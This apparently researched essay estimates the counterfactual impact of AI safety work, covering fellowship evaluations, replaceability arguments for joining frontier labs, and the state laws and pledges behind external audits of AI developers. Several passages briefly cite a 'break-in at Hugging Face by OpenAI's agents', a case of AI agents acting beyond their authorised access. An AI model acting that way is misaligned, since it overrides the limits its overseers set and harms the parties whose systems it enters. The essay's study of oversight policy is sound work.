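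The most useful survey of AI safety itself is Żurek (2026), *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on what organisations and individuals had published about hiring over roughly three years. Junior technical researchers are plentiful. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships this year, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The field is short of senior researchers who can mentor, research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work in AI safety worldwide. Information security experts are also in demand. Policy organisations seem to want people who understand both the technology and government, but very little has been published about their needs. Żurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, so the list may reflect their problems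 more than those of other organisations.

MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations turn promising people away even when they can afford to pay them. They look for people who need almost no supervision, and trust a colleague's recommendation more than credentials or publications. At some large organisations, a cap on headcount limited hiring, which is the d = 0 case.

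To see how a shortage of supervisors affects k, suppose a senior researcher produces 3 units of research a year and can also supervise four juniors who produce 1 unit each. If she comes from outside AI safety and a funder will pay for the juniors, hiring her adds up to 7 units. If she was already supervising four people at another safety group, hiring her may only move the 7 units from that group to her new one. A junior who gets one of the four places ahead of a runner-up who is 79 percent as good adds 0.21 units, plus or minus the effect of the runner-up doing something else instead. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether they would have worked on AI safety anyway for senior staff, and on who else wanted the place for juniors.

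For the same reason, the field probably can't fix a shortage in one role by moving people from another short-staffed role. A grantmaker told Żurek that moving an experienced safety researcher into grantmaking often does more harm than good, so foundations tend to hire young people and train them. Hiring operations staff looks more promising, because a good head of operations can enable an organisation to hire several more researchers, and organisations can fill posts such as finance and law with people who have never worked in AI safety. But Żurek reports that candidates for senior operations posts are usually either experienced or committed to the cause, and seldom both.

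Even a highly selective programme may have places that nobody else would have filled. Many research fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, as in Kuhn's threshold hiring, so one more applicant who clears the bar displaces nobody. Żurek also thinks that programmes reject many good people more or less by accident, because staff have so little time for each application and even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with performance. A programme that passed the applicants it narrowly rejected on to others could therefore add researchers without finding new applicants.

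AI may soon make juniors even more replaceable. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. But future mentors come from today's juniors. In the 60-month model, a junior who needs three years before she can supervise others has a 40 percent chance of reaching that point before the critical date. An estimate that counts only her first job omits the value of her possible mentoring, while one that assumes she will become a mentor gives that value full weight when it should get less than half.

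### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People offered a job at a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models, sometimes argue that taking it does no harm because somebody else would do the same work. Some go further and argue that it does good because the person hired instead would care less about safety. The argument is older than these companies. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) used replaceability as one of four reasons to consider a lucrative career that funds donations, and discussed objections to choosing a morally controversial one. In his essay, Kuhn attacks the cruder claim that an unethical industry will do the same damage whether or not you join it. Todd told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours had never said this, but admitted in a 2015 article that it had at times used a simple version of replaceability as a partial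 defence of potentially harmful jobs.

The labour-market formula gives little support to the claim of no harm. An extra worker adds nothing only if the number of posts is fixed or other workers are endlessly willing to come and go. AI companies competing for a small pool of exceptional researchers are close to the opposite case, with a high d and a low s. A junior engineer whom a company could replace within a week is in a different position, but the people who get the most attractive offers are generally the hardest to replace. It would be inconsistent for them to assume they are exceptional when estimating their influence, then discount the harm because someone else could have done the job.

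Counting what the runner-up does next can raise the estimated harm of taking a job. Suppose the job does 10 units of harm a year, and there is a 60 percent chance that a runner-up 90 percent as productive would have taken it. Accepting the job then adds 4.6 units of harm (10 − 0.6 × 9). If the runner-up instead does the same work at another AI company, in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the figure returns to 10. It stays at 4.6 only if he does something harmless.

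To illustrate roughly how much harm one more capabilities researcher does, suppose 5,000 researchers are advancing AI, the critical date is 60 months away, and the rate of progress is proportional to their number. One more researcher brings the date forward by 60/5,001 months, or about nine hours. If 1,000 people work on safety, they lose nine hours each, which adds up to about 12 months of one person's work. A safety researcher would contribute 60 months over the same period, so each extra capabilities researcher cancels about a fifth of one safety researcher's work. If the market adjusts so that joining the company adds only 0.6 of a researcher, the loss is about 7.2 months.

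On those figures, a well-paid engineer could in principle make up for the lost time by donating. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, 7.2 months of their work costs $180,000, or $36,000 for each of the five years. If an extra funded post adds only 0.4 of a safety researcher, she would need to give $90,000 a year. But this calculation leaves out any contribution she makes to a model that turns out to be dangerous, as well as the money and rivals that her employer's success may attract. It may also overstate her effect on the date if computing power limits progress more than staff do.

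Whether a careful person does good by taking the job depends on what she would do differently from her replacement. Hoping to be a good influence is too vague to put into an estimate, but she might have the authority to delay a release or be willing to report a concern that her replacement would keep quiet about. MATS found that frontier companies often fill the posts that put safety methods into their products with their own engineers. If a safety specialist turns down such a post, it will therefore probably go to someone who knows the company's systems better than she does but may know less about the risks. Her advantage would then be in noticing problems, which changes little if the team has no power to act on them.

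Some reasons for refusing a harmful job apply whatever the value of k. Most moral theories that don't judge acts solely by their consequences forbid harming someone even if that person will suffer the same harm anyway. In Todd's example, it isn't right for you to shoot someone just because a hitman is about to do so. Doing harmful work can also have other bad consequences, such as damaging a person's character and reputation and encouraging others to follow. A company can make the same replaceability argument by saying that a rival would build the same model, but a company that holds back can also change what its rivals and governments do, which a single engineer rarely can.

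## Measuring what training programmes add

When a fellowship reports that 60 percent of its graduates work in AI safety, k depends on how many of them would be doing so if it had not admitted them. There are six common ways to estimate this, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of participants | Participants' guesses about their own careers | Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done |
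| Before-and-after tracking | What participants were doing when they applied | Many would have changed careers anyway |
| Outside assessment | The assessor's judgement | Assessors often rely on the same surveys |
| Comparison with rejected applicants | What rejected applicants went on to do | Admitted applicants were stronger to begin with |
| Regression discontinuity | Applicants just below the cutoff | It needs many applicants and says little about the best ones |
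| Randomised admission | Applicants who lost a lottery | The programme gives up some control over whom it admits |

None of these shows whether an employer would have found somebody equally good, which is the other half of the test for new recruits described earlier. Finding that out requires asking the employers.

### Asking participants

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46 percent) answered. Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't answer were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer, which makes the low end more plausible.

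By coincidence, 78 percent also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68 percent had published any alignment research, so the 78 percent is presumably a share of that group, or about 38 people. MATS combined the two answers, which makes k hard to estimate. If "possibly" means a 20 percent chance that MATS made the difference and "probably" means 70 percent, k for the publications is between about 0.16 (if everyone meant "possibly") and 0.55 (if everyone meant "probably"). Some alumni also reported publishing sooner, 10 percent by more than six months and 14 percent by one to six months.

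In the survey, 30 percent of alumni also said they would have come without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. She may be right, but their answer could also mean that the programme was so useful that they would have attended unpaid. It is better evidence about the stipend, which by their own account made little difference to whether they came.

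The most striking claims come from founders. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that case could matter more than the rest of the survey. But he knows much more about his own plans than about who else might have started a similar organisation. Jesse Hoogland said that MATS probably brought Timaeus's research agenda forward by more than a year. He also told Manifund, as described earlier, that his first grant let the group start months sooner. Some of those months may overlap, in which case MATS and Manifund can't both count them.

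Participants can also be wrong about whether a programme helped them. NextBillion, a website on business and development, describes an advisory programme for farmers whose organisers ran a satisfaction survey alongside a randomised trial in 2024. The survey was favourable, with more promoters than detractors, but the trial found that the programme had failed in its main aim of teaching farmers good agricultural practice. MATS alumni may be better judges of what they learned, but they face a harder question, because they have to imagine how several years of their careers would have gone without the programme.

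MATS is working on an updated analysis. An unsigned website about MATS alumni already gives results from a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, but it isn't a substitute for that analysis. The share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to more than 80 percent in the website's summary but 83 to 100 percent in its table.

Funders can avoid some of these problems by starting from people in the field and asking how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes two such surveys, which Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 60 percent of the people Coefficient surveyed named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The programmes didn't choose the respondents, so they couldn't select their happiest alumni. But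 the surveys mostly missed people who took the same courses and went on to do something else. A respondent who names three projects can also be counted as a success for all three.

### Tracking careers

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, traced the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course. It judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Twenty of those 105 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans to enter the field, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better.

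Counting only the 20 gives a k of about 0.19 for the 105. If the course also brought the other 85 into the field six months early, each of them counts as 0.19 of a researcher in the 60-month model, and k rises to 0.34. The course cost about £150,000 at £440 per student, which is about £1,400 for each of the 105 or £7,500 for each of the 20.

Either value of k could be too high or too low. Some of the 85 might have dropped their plans without the course. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway when ChatGPT came out later that year. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest after advanced language models appeared, although it doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Before-and-after tracking counts all of the surge's effect on participants as an effect of the course.

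BlueDot could have estimated the effect of the surge by using the same method to trace the 108 applicants it didn't admit, then comparing the two groups. But it had accepted three quarters of all applicants, so the rest were probably much less suited to the field, and the comparison would have overstated the course's effect.

The largest tracking exercise, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers nine fellowships. Clay compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles of their attendees and found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. He calls this figure directional because he judged quickly who counted as working in the field. The profiles also leave out anyone who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who had moved on to something else might not have mentioned it.

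Clay's data are more informative about double counting. Of the 647, 139 had attended at least one other fellowship, so if each programme claims every graduate who gets a safety job, their combined total will count some people more than once. He also estimated that about 30 had gone to frontier AI companies in roles outside the safety teams. If all 30 were advancing capabilities, they would offset the work of about six safety researchers, using the illustrative figures from the previous section. That loss should be compared with the number of people who work in AI safety because of a fellowship, rather than with all of the roughly 520 who stayed in the field. Clay calls that number "The Golden Egg" and has asked for help estimating it.

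### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined what 17 training programmes had published about their own results. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

| What the programmes had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
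| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to their headline figure | 2 |

Some of the strongest claims had the least support. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, said that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had. Kairos raised $50 million after what it called a shallow review of around 80 people.

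Only AI Safety Camp, which has a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors wrote that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more involved afterwards may not have needed the camp to do so. Outside assessors have less reason to exaggerate a programme's effect, but if they see only its participants, they still have to guess what those people would have done without it.

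Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programmes had no strong reason to do the same. He also said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. He thought these investigations might be better than an independent study, because few people outside the main funders have the expertise to judge the value of safety research. Another commenter objected that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what a programme adds.

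Coefficient's estimates may well be good, because it has paid for many of these programmes and seen more of their data than anyone else. But other donors can't use unpublished estimates, and Coefficient has some stake in finding that its own grants worked. A commenter from Manifund asked it to publish at least its analyses of grants above $10 million. That would let outsiders check the k it assumed, even if the underlying data had to stay private.

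The audit did prompt one organisation, ML4Good, which runs short training camps, to publish an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. In it, ML4Good gives the survey's response rate, tries to correct for people who didn't answer, and reports a full cost per outcome. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort.

### Applicants on either side of the cutoff

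ML4Good will have to decide which rejected applicants to follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of a programme's graduates have AI safety jobs 18 months after the admission decision, compared with 15 percent of everyone it rejected. The 45-point gap gives a k of 0.75. But many of the rejected applicants had little chance of a safety job with or without the programme. If 45 percent of those who narrowly missed a place have such jobs, the gap is 15 points and k is 0.25. For the $100 million programme described earlier, using the lower k raises the break-even risk from about 1.3 percent to 4 percent.

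People just below the cutoff make a good comparison group only if the selectors can't tell them apart from those just above it. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". So a difference of a few tenths of a point at admission probably means very little.

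She therefore proposes a regression discontinuity, the design that Jacob and Lefgren used for medical research grants. An applicant has a score S and the programme admits everyone at or above a cutoff c. Let A be 1 for those admitted and 0 for the rest, and let Y be 1 for those working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The study then estimates

Y = α + τA + β(S − c) + γA(S − c) + error

This fits one straight line to applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. The lines may slope upwards, since stronger applicants tend to do better anyway. The quantity of interest is τ, the jump between the two lines at the cutoff.

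Thomas-Walters points to two precedents. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt applied the near-miss approach to early-career research grants in 2018, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee studied a start-up accelerator the same year. Both studies looked at programmes that select people or teams competitively, much as AI safety fellowships do.

Much of the data already exists. Programmes keep application scores, and anyone can look up on LinkedIn whether an applicant now works in AI safety, so the study would not disturb current participants. The programmes would need fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data. One commenter worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was good. To prevent that, the programmes could publicly register their outcome measures in advance and have someone who doesn't know who was admitted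 classify the applicants' careers.

MATS, the largest fellowship, may not fit the equation neatly. A 2026 analysis of its admissions, on the same website as the alumni figures, appears to draw on internal records but lists no author or publisher, so MATS would need to confirm it. According to the analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and the 600 or so with the highest scores reached the final stage. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, which led to about 120 offers and 63 places on waiting lists.

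Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff at 600 would not help measure the programme's effect, even though the cutoff depends on a single score, because people near the bottom of the 600 almost never got an offer. If reaching the final stage raised their chance of a place by 1 percentage point, and a place raised their chance of a safety job by 15 percentage points, then passing the cutoff would raise their chance of a safety job by only 0.15 percentage points. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on that mentor's waiting list.

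### How many applicants a study needs

Take the 45 and 60 percent from the example. (The 60 percent is not far from reality. In MATS's follow-up of the 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months.) Let p₁ be the share of admitted applicants with safety jobs and p₀ the share of near-misses. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, a simple comparison needs this many people in each group:

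n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This comes to 170. A discontinuity study needs about four times as many, because it estimates the height of each line at its end, where the data pin it down least. (If scores are spread evenly, the variance of a fitted line at its end is four times its variance in the middle.)

| Share with safety jobs, near-misses against admitted | Simple comparison, people per group | Discontinuity, people on each side |
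|---|---|---|
| 45% against 55% | 390 | 1,550 |
| 45% against 60% | 170 | 680 |
| 45% against 65% | 93 | 370 |
| 45% against 75% | 38 | 150 |

No single programme has that many people near its cutoff. Thomas-Walters puts cohorts at 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA, and 12 to 16 for LASR. If a third of each cohort is close to the cutoff, the three together supply about 35 people per round, and a simple comparison would take five rounds. If all 17 programmes contributed ten people each, a simple comparison would take one round and a regression discontinuity design would take four. The result would be an average across the programmes and would not show which of them worked.

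Researchers can pool data from programmes that score applicants differently by measuring each applicant's distance from the cutoff within their own round. One commenter with hiring experience warned that panels often use the same label for different qualities without noticing. This would make the ranking less precise, but would also make applicants near the cutoff more alike.

A small study could still be worth doing. With 35 people in each group, a measured gap of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. That result couldn't rule out that the programmes made no difference, but it would rule out a gap above about 38 points, and so a k above 0.63. This would be enough to refute a programme's claim to have caused all of its placements. But readers might wrongly take a failure to detect an effect in so small a study as proof that there was none.

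### What the gap at the cutoff measures

Some applicants who narrowly miss a place attend another fellowship, as many of the people in Clay's data did, so the study compares a programme with the applicants' next-best option. This is the right comparison for a funder considering a few more places at MATS, but not for judging whether fellowships as a whole are worthwhile. If every rejected applicant found an equally good fellowship elsewhere, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants would be zero however much they all learned.

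Comparing accepted and rejected applicants can also overstate what a programme adds. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection can demoralise people and lead them to leave AI safety altogether. If so, part of the gap between the two groups comes from harm to those turned away.

Admitted applicants may also take jobs from near-misses. In the MATS survey, 38 percent of alumni said the programme had given them career capital that employers could recognise. Suppose 100 admitted applicants and 100 near-misses are equally good, and 50 of each would get safety jobs without the programme. If employers give seven of the near-misses' jobs to the programme's graduates instead, 57 admitted applicants and 43 near-misses are hired. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 14 points, although the field has gained nobody. The French job-counselling experiment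 described earlier found this kind of displacement by comparing whole labour markets, but AI safety has no second job market to compare.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a graduate, who else was in the final group and what they would have done without that graduate. Of the organisations she looked at, only 80,000 Hours had come close to this. It reported 15 placements in which the employer hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering.

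Employers can also benefit from preferring a programme's graduates. One commenter argued that a fellowship's selection saves employers the work of finding and assessing candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real benefit, even if the programme adds no researchers. If it saved 40 hours of staff time per hire, at the $150 an hour used earlier for a researcher, each placement would be worth $6,000 to the employer. This saving belongs on a separate line of the estimate, because saving an employer time doesn't make the programme responsible for the graduate's whole career.

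Kidd's main objection was that MATS aims chiefly to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect every placement to depend on it. If near-misses found the same jobs six months later, the two groups could look identical in a study that checks only who has a job after 18 months. Thomas-Walters replied that the study can instead measure the time to each person's first safety job. A lead of six months would give a k of about 0.19 in the 60-month model, so a programme can speed up careers as Kidd intends and still deserve credit for only about a fifth of its graduates' work.

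### The best participants

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a different difficulty. In a camp of 15, the best three may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the organisers run the camp mostly for those three. A study of applicants near the admission cutoff would leave them out.

Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety without help, so their impact may be large but their k small. Suppose the three strongest participants each later produce 20 units of useful research, the other 12 each produce 4, and a discontinuity study finds a k of 0.3 at the cutoff. If that k applies to everyone, the camp adds 32.4 units, including 18 from the strongest three. If the strongest three have a k of only 0.1, the camp adds 20.4 units, including 6 from them.

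Neither side has data on the k of the best applicants. A programme could learn something about it by following strong applicants who won a place but couldn't take it up for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a refused visa, though there would be few of them. The estimate at the cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, since the additional ten people would come from just below the line. It is a poor basis for closing the programme, because that would also affect the best applicants.

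### Admission by lottery

Choosing participants by lottery would make the comparison cleaner. If the lottery included strong applicants as well as marginal ones, it would also show what the programme adds for the best participants. A commenter from global health suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Outside AI safety, Malengo, which supports Ugandan students in Germany, reports results from a randomised trial alongside its own survey.

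Kidd objected that only a few years may remain before AI matches human abilities, so every cohort matters. He also objected that MATS depends on its mentors, who volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and want only the best. Forcing weaker fellows on them, he argued, could drive them away.

How much a lottery lowers the expected performance of those admitted depends on how many places it covers. Suppose MATS has 2,200 applicants for 120 places, and selection scores are related to performance as in the earlier hiring example. In the first design below, MATS admits the top 100 as usual and draws lots among the next 40 for the last 20 places. In the second, it draws lots among the top 240 for all 120 places.

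| | Lottery for the last 20 places | Lottery for all 120 places |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the cohort's output | 0.1% | 4% |
| Loss if output is log-normal, as in the earlier example | 0.3% | 14% |
| Margin of error on a 15-point gap | 31 points | 12 points |

Kidd's first objection is a good one against the full lottery, especially if a few people do most of the valuable work, but it has little force against a lottery for the last 20 places, which would barely lower the cohort's overall talent. His point about mentors applies to both lotteries. MATS has about 100 mentors, so if even one quit because of the lottery, the programme would lose about 1 percent of its capacity, several times what it would lose by admitting slightly weaker people. MATS could reduce this risk by holding draws only where a mentor says that two applicants are equally good.

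A lottery is easier to justify near the cutoff, where chance already strongly affects who gets a place, though it would seem harsh to reject the single best applicant this way. A commenter suggested announcing the lottery in advance and giving a certificate to the applicants who lose, showing that they had qualified. This would be kind to them and would reduce the effect of the programme's name on employers, so any remaining difference in outcomes between them and those admitted would better reflect the training.

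The small lottery is too imprecise to be useful for one programme, but ten randomised places at each of the 17 programmes would provide the 170 people per group that a simple comparison needs. However, Kidd says that the most important outcomes, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the fellowship, and in the 60-month model there is a 30 percent chance that the critical date arrives within 18 months. A study of past applicants avoids that wait because 18 months have already passed for the earlier cohorts. As Thomas-Walters told Kidd, urgency is an argument for starting with those records.

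## Policies that were coming regardless

A fellowship can choose some participants by lottery and compare them with the applicants who weren't chosen, but a campaign for an AI law has no such comparison group. If the law passes, every organization that worked on it can claim credit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei credits Anthropic, the company he runs, with helping to pass AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. How much of this claimed effect is counterfactual depends on whether those states would have passed the laws without Anthropic, and if so, when and with what provisions.

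### More likely, earlier or stronger

A campaign can get a law passed that would otherwise never have passed, get a law passed sooner, or strengthen its provisions. We can measure the first two effects in the same unit, the number of extra years the law is in force.

Suppose a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing this year, and a campaign raises that to 60 percent. If the bill fails, there is a 50 percent chance that it passes two years later, and otherwise it is dead. Over ten years, passing now gives ten years of law. Failing now gives eight years half the time, or four years on average. The campaign therefore gains six years when it tips the vote, which happens 10 percent of the time:

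0.1 × (10 − 0.5 × 8) = 0.6 years

Of the 0.6 years, 0.5 come from cases where the law would never have passed otherwise, and 0.1 from cases where it passes two years earlier.

In five of every six cases where the bill passes with the campaigners' help, it would have passed anyway. When it passes, the campaign has therefore added one expected year, not the ten that the campaigners will be tempted to claim, so k is 0.1. For the $100 million programme described earlier, this raises the break-even risk from 1 to 10 percent.

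More generally, let Δp be the increase in the chance of passage, r the chance that a failed bill passes later, d the delay, and T the period that matters. The campaign adds

Δp × [(1 − r)·T + r·d]

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the gain from 0.6 to 0.28 years. Campaigns for popular bills therefore tend to add little, because legislators reintroduce those bills when they fail.

Ten years may also be too long. If Congress overrode state AI laws three years from now, the campaign would add only 0.25 years. And laws take time to start working. Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until January 2028. In the 60-month model, a law passed today with the same 18-month lag has a 70 percent chance of operating by the critical date, and one passed two years later has a 30 percent chance. The campaign raises the chance that the law is operating by then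 by 5.5 percentage points.

A campaign can also change a bill's text without changing its chance of passing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely tracking California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its most notable addition is a mandatory independent audit. A group that persuaded the sponsors to add the audit should count only the audits' effects as its impact, because Illinois might well have copied the rest from the other two states anyway.

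Stronger provisions can lose a bill votes. Suppose a law is worth 3 units a year without audits and 4 with them. If insisting on audits lowers the chance of passage from 80 to 60 percent, and the bill gets only one attempt, both versions have an expected value of 2.4 units a year, so the campaign for audits has added no expected value.

An early law can also be worse than a later one. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. If legislators can write a law that is 25 percent more effective by waiting two years, eight years of the better law do as much good as ten years of the earlier one. This assumes that the early law doesn't contribute to the later one. It seems that it can, since Illinois legislators expanded a template that two other states had already adopted.

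### Estimating what would have happened

In *process tracing*, an evaluator lists rival explanations for a policy, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it in drafts, emails and dates. Some evidence can only rule an explanation out. For example, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Illinois's audit bill had cleared the legislature by 29 May, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July can't have led the legislature to require audits.

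Other evidence makes an explanation more likely. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a group's briefing led to the audit clause, then finds that the clause uses the briefing's wording. If such a match is four times as likely when the briefing was the source as when it was not, the probability rises to 50 percent. In the parts of SB 315 that follow the California and New York laws, matching wording would be almost no evidence of the group's influence, because everyone was copying the same texts. Even if the group certainly supplied the clause, the sponsor might have been able to get a similar one from somebody else.

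*Contribution analysis* starts from the campaign's account of how it was supposed to work. A group might say that it briefed a senator's staff, the senator proposed an amendment, and the committee accepted it. The evaluator checks each step and looks for other explanations. This can expose a false claim, such as when the staff never read the briefing. But six groups could all pass these checks for the same clause. A finding that a group "contributed" is also compatible with almost any k above zero.

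*Comparison with similar jurisdictions* comes closest to an experiment. If AI bills pass in six out of ten states with a campaign and three out of ten without one, the campaigns seem to add 30 percentage points. But advocates prefer to spend money where they expect to win, so some of that gap would exist without them. States also copy each other. If California's law made the Illinois law more likely, comparing the two states makes a campaign in California look less effective than it was, because it helped the Illinois law too. Spillovers had the opposite effect in the French job-counselling experiment, where they made the programme look better than it was.

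Interviews with decision-makers can reveal things that were never written down. But a senator may give an ally too much credit, or present the ally's idea as her own. She also has to guess what she would have done without the ally, just as the fellowship alumni had to guess what they would have done without the fellowship. It is better to ask her what the draft said before she met the ally, which clauses she was ready to drop, and who else had asked for the same thing.

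According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, the Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, so no lobbyist decided the final vote by winning over a few undecided members. A group could still have shaped the text or persuaded a powerful opponent not to block the bill, so the sponsors and the opponents who gave way are the people to interview.

Forecasts recorded before the campaign avoid hindsight, which makes a law that passed look inevitable. A funder can ask forecasters how likely the law is to pass with the campaign and without it, and the difference between the two probabilities is Δp. Once the campaign goes ahead, though, nobody can check the forecast that assumed no campaign.

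News can also distort the comparison. A funder might credit a campaign that began in June 2026 with a rise in support that came from the Hugging Face break-in. Forecasting similar bills that have no campaign would help separate the two effects. Even then, if forecasters are right that bills like these pass half the time without help, a funder would need nearly 200 campaigns to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent from the outcomes.

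For most campaigns, the estimate of Δp will therefore remain a judgement. Process tracing and interviews can correct its worst mistakes, especially when they show that the bill had enough support to pass before the campaign began.

### Where the outside audits of 2026 came from

In 2026, frontier AI developers acquired several separate reasons to let outsiders check their safety work:

| Source | Whom it binds | What it provides for |
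|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | An annual independent audit |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | A state registry with standards for independence |
| Anthropic's September pledge | Nobody, legally | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's |
| OpenAI's September pledge | Nobody, legally | The same |
| White House accord, September | Nobody, legally | An external auditor or evaluator, and three other layers of control |

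Anyone who worked on one of these policies could claim credit for independent auditing. Each policy's contribution depends on what the others would have achieved without it.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and that California and New York law have no similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from disclosure to verification, since earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A large developer could afford to ignore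 the law, although it might be reluctant to justify doing so.

To see what SB 315 adds to the voluntary pledges, suppose embedded evaluators at one company are worth 1 unit a year and the Illinois audit is worth 0.5. (A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules, while an embedded evaluator can also look for problems the rules don't cover.) Suppose also that the audit adds nothing if embedded evaluators are present, and that there is a 70 percent chance they will still be there in 2028. The expected value for that year is then 0.7 without the law and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, with it, so the law adds 0.15 units and k is 0.3.

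The pledge adds 0.7 units in 2027, before the required audits begin, and 0.35 in 2028, when the company would have had to accept an audit anyway. It adds value mostly because it starts earlier and goes deeper than the law. The law adds value because the company might go back on its pledge.

But the law might also lower the 70 percent chance that the company keeps its embedded evaluators. A company that must pay for an audit may decide that one set of outsiders is enough and end the voluntary arrangement. If the chance fell to 40 percent, the expected value with the law would be 0.7, the same as without it. If it fell further, the law would do harm. An impact evaluator could check in 2028 whether companies reduce outsiders' access once the audits begin.

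CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which covers the state's registry of AI auditors, together with SB 813. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Businesses could already hire independent testers, so the two laws do little by themselves to increase the number of audits, but they could make audits more trustworthy. The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters summarised before the signing lets a state agency investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

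A registry addresses a real weakness in the pledges. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. But a registry can improve only the audits that take place. If it makes each audit 10 percent more informative, it adds ten times as much with 50 audits as with five, so its impact depends largely on how many audits Illinois and the companies bring about.

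### What the pledges and the accord changed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. His two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development were the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

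Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit, had already carried out several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. The pledge should therefore get credit only for what the new arrangement adds to those reviews. According to NDTV, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings.

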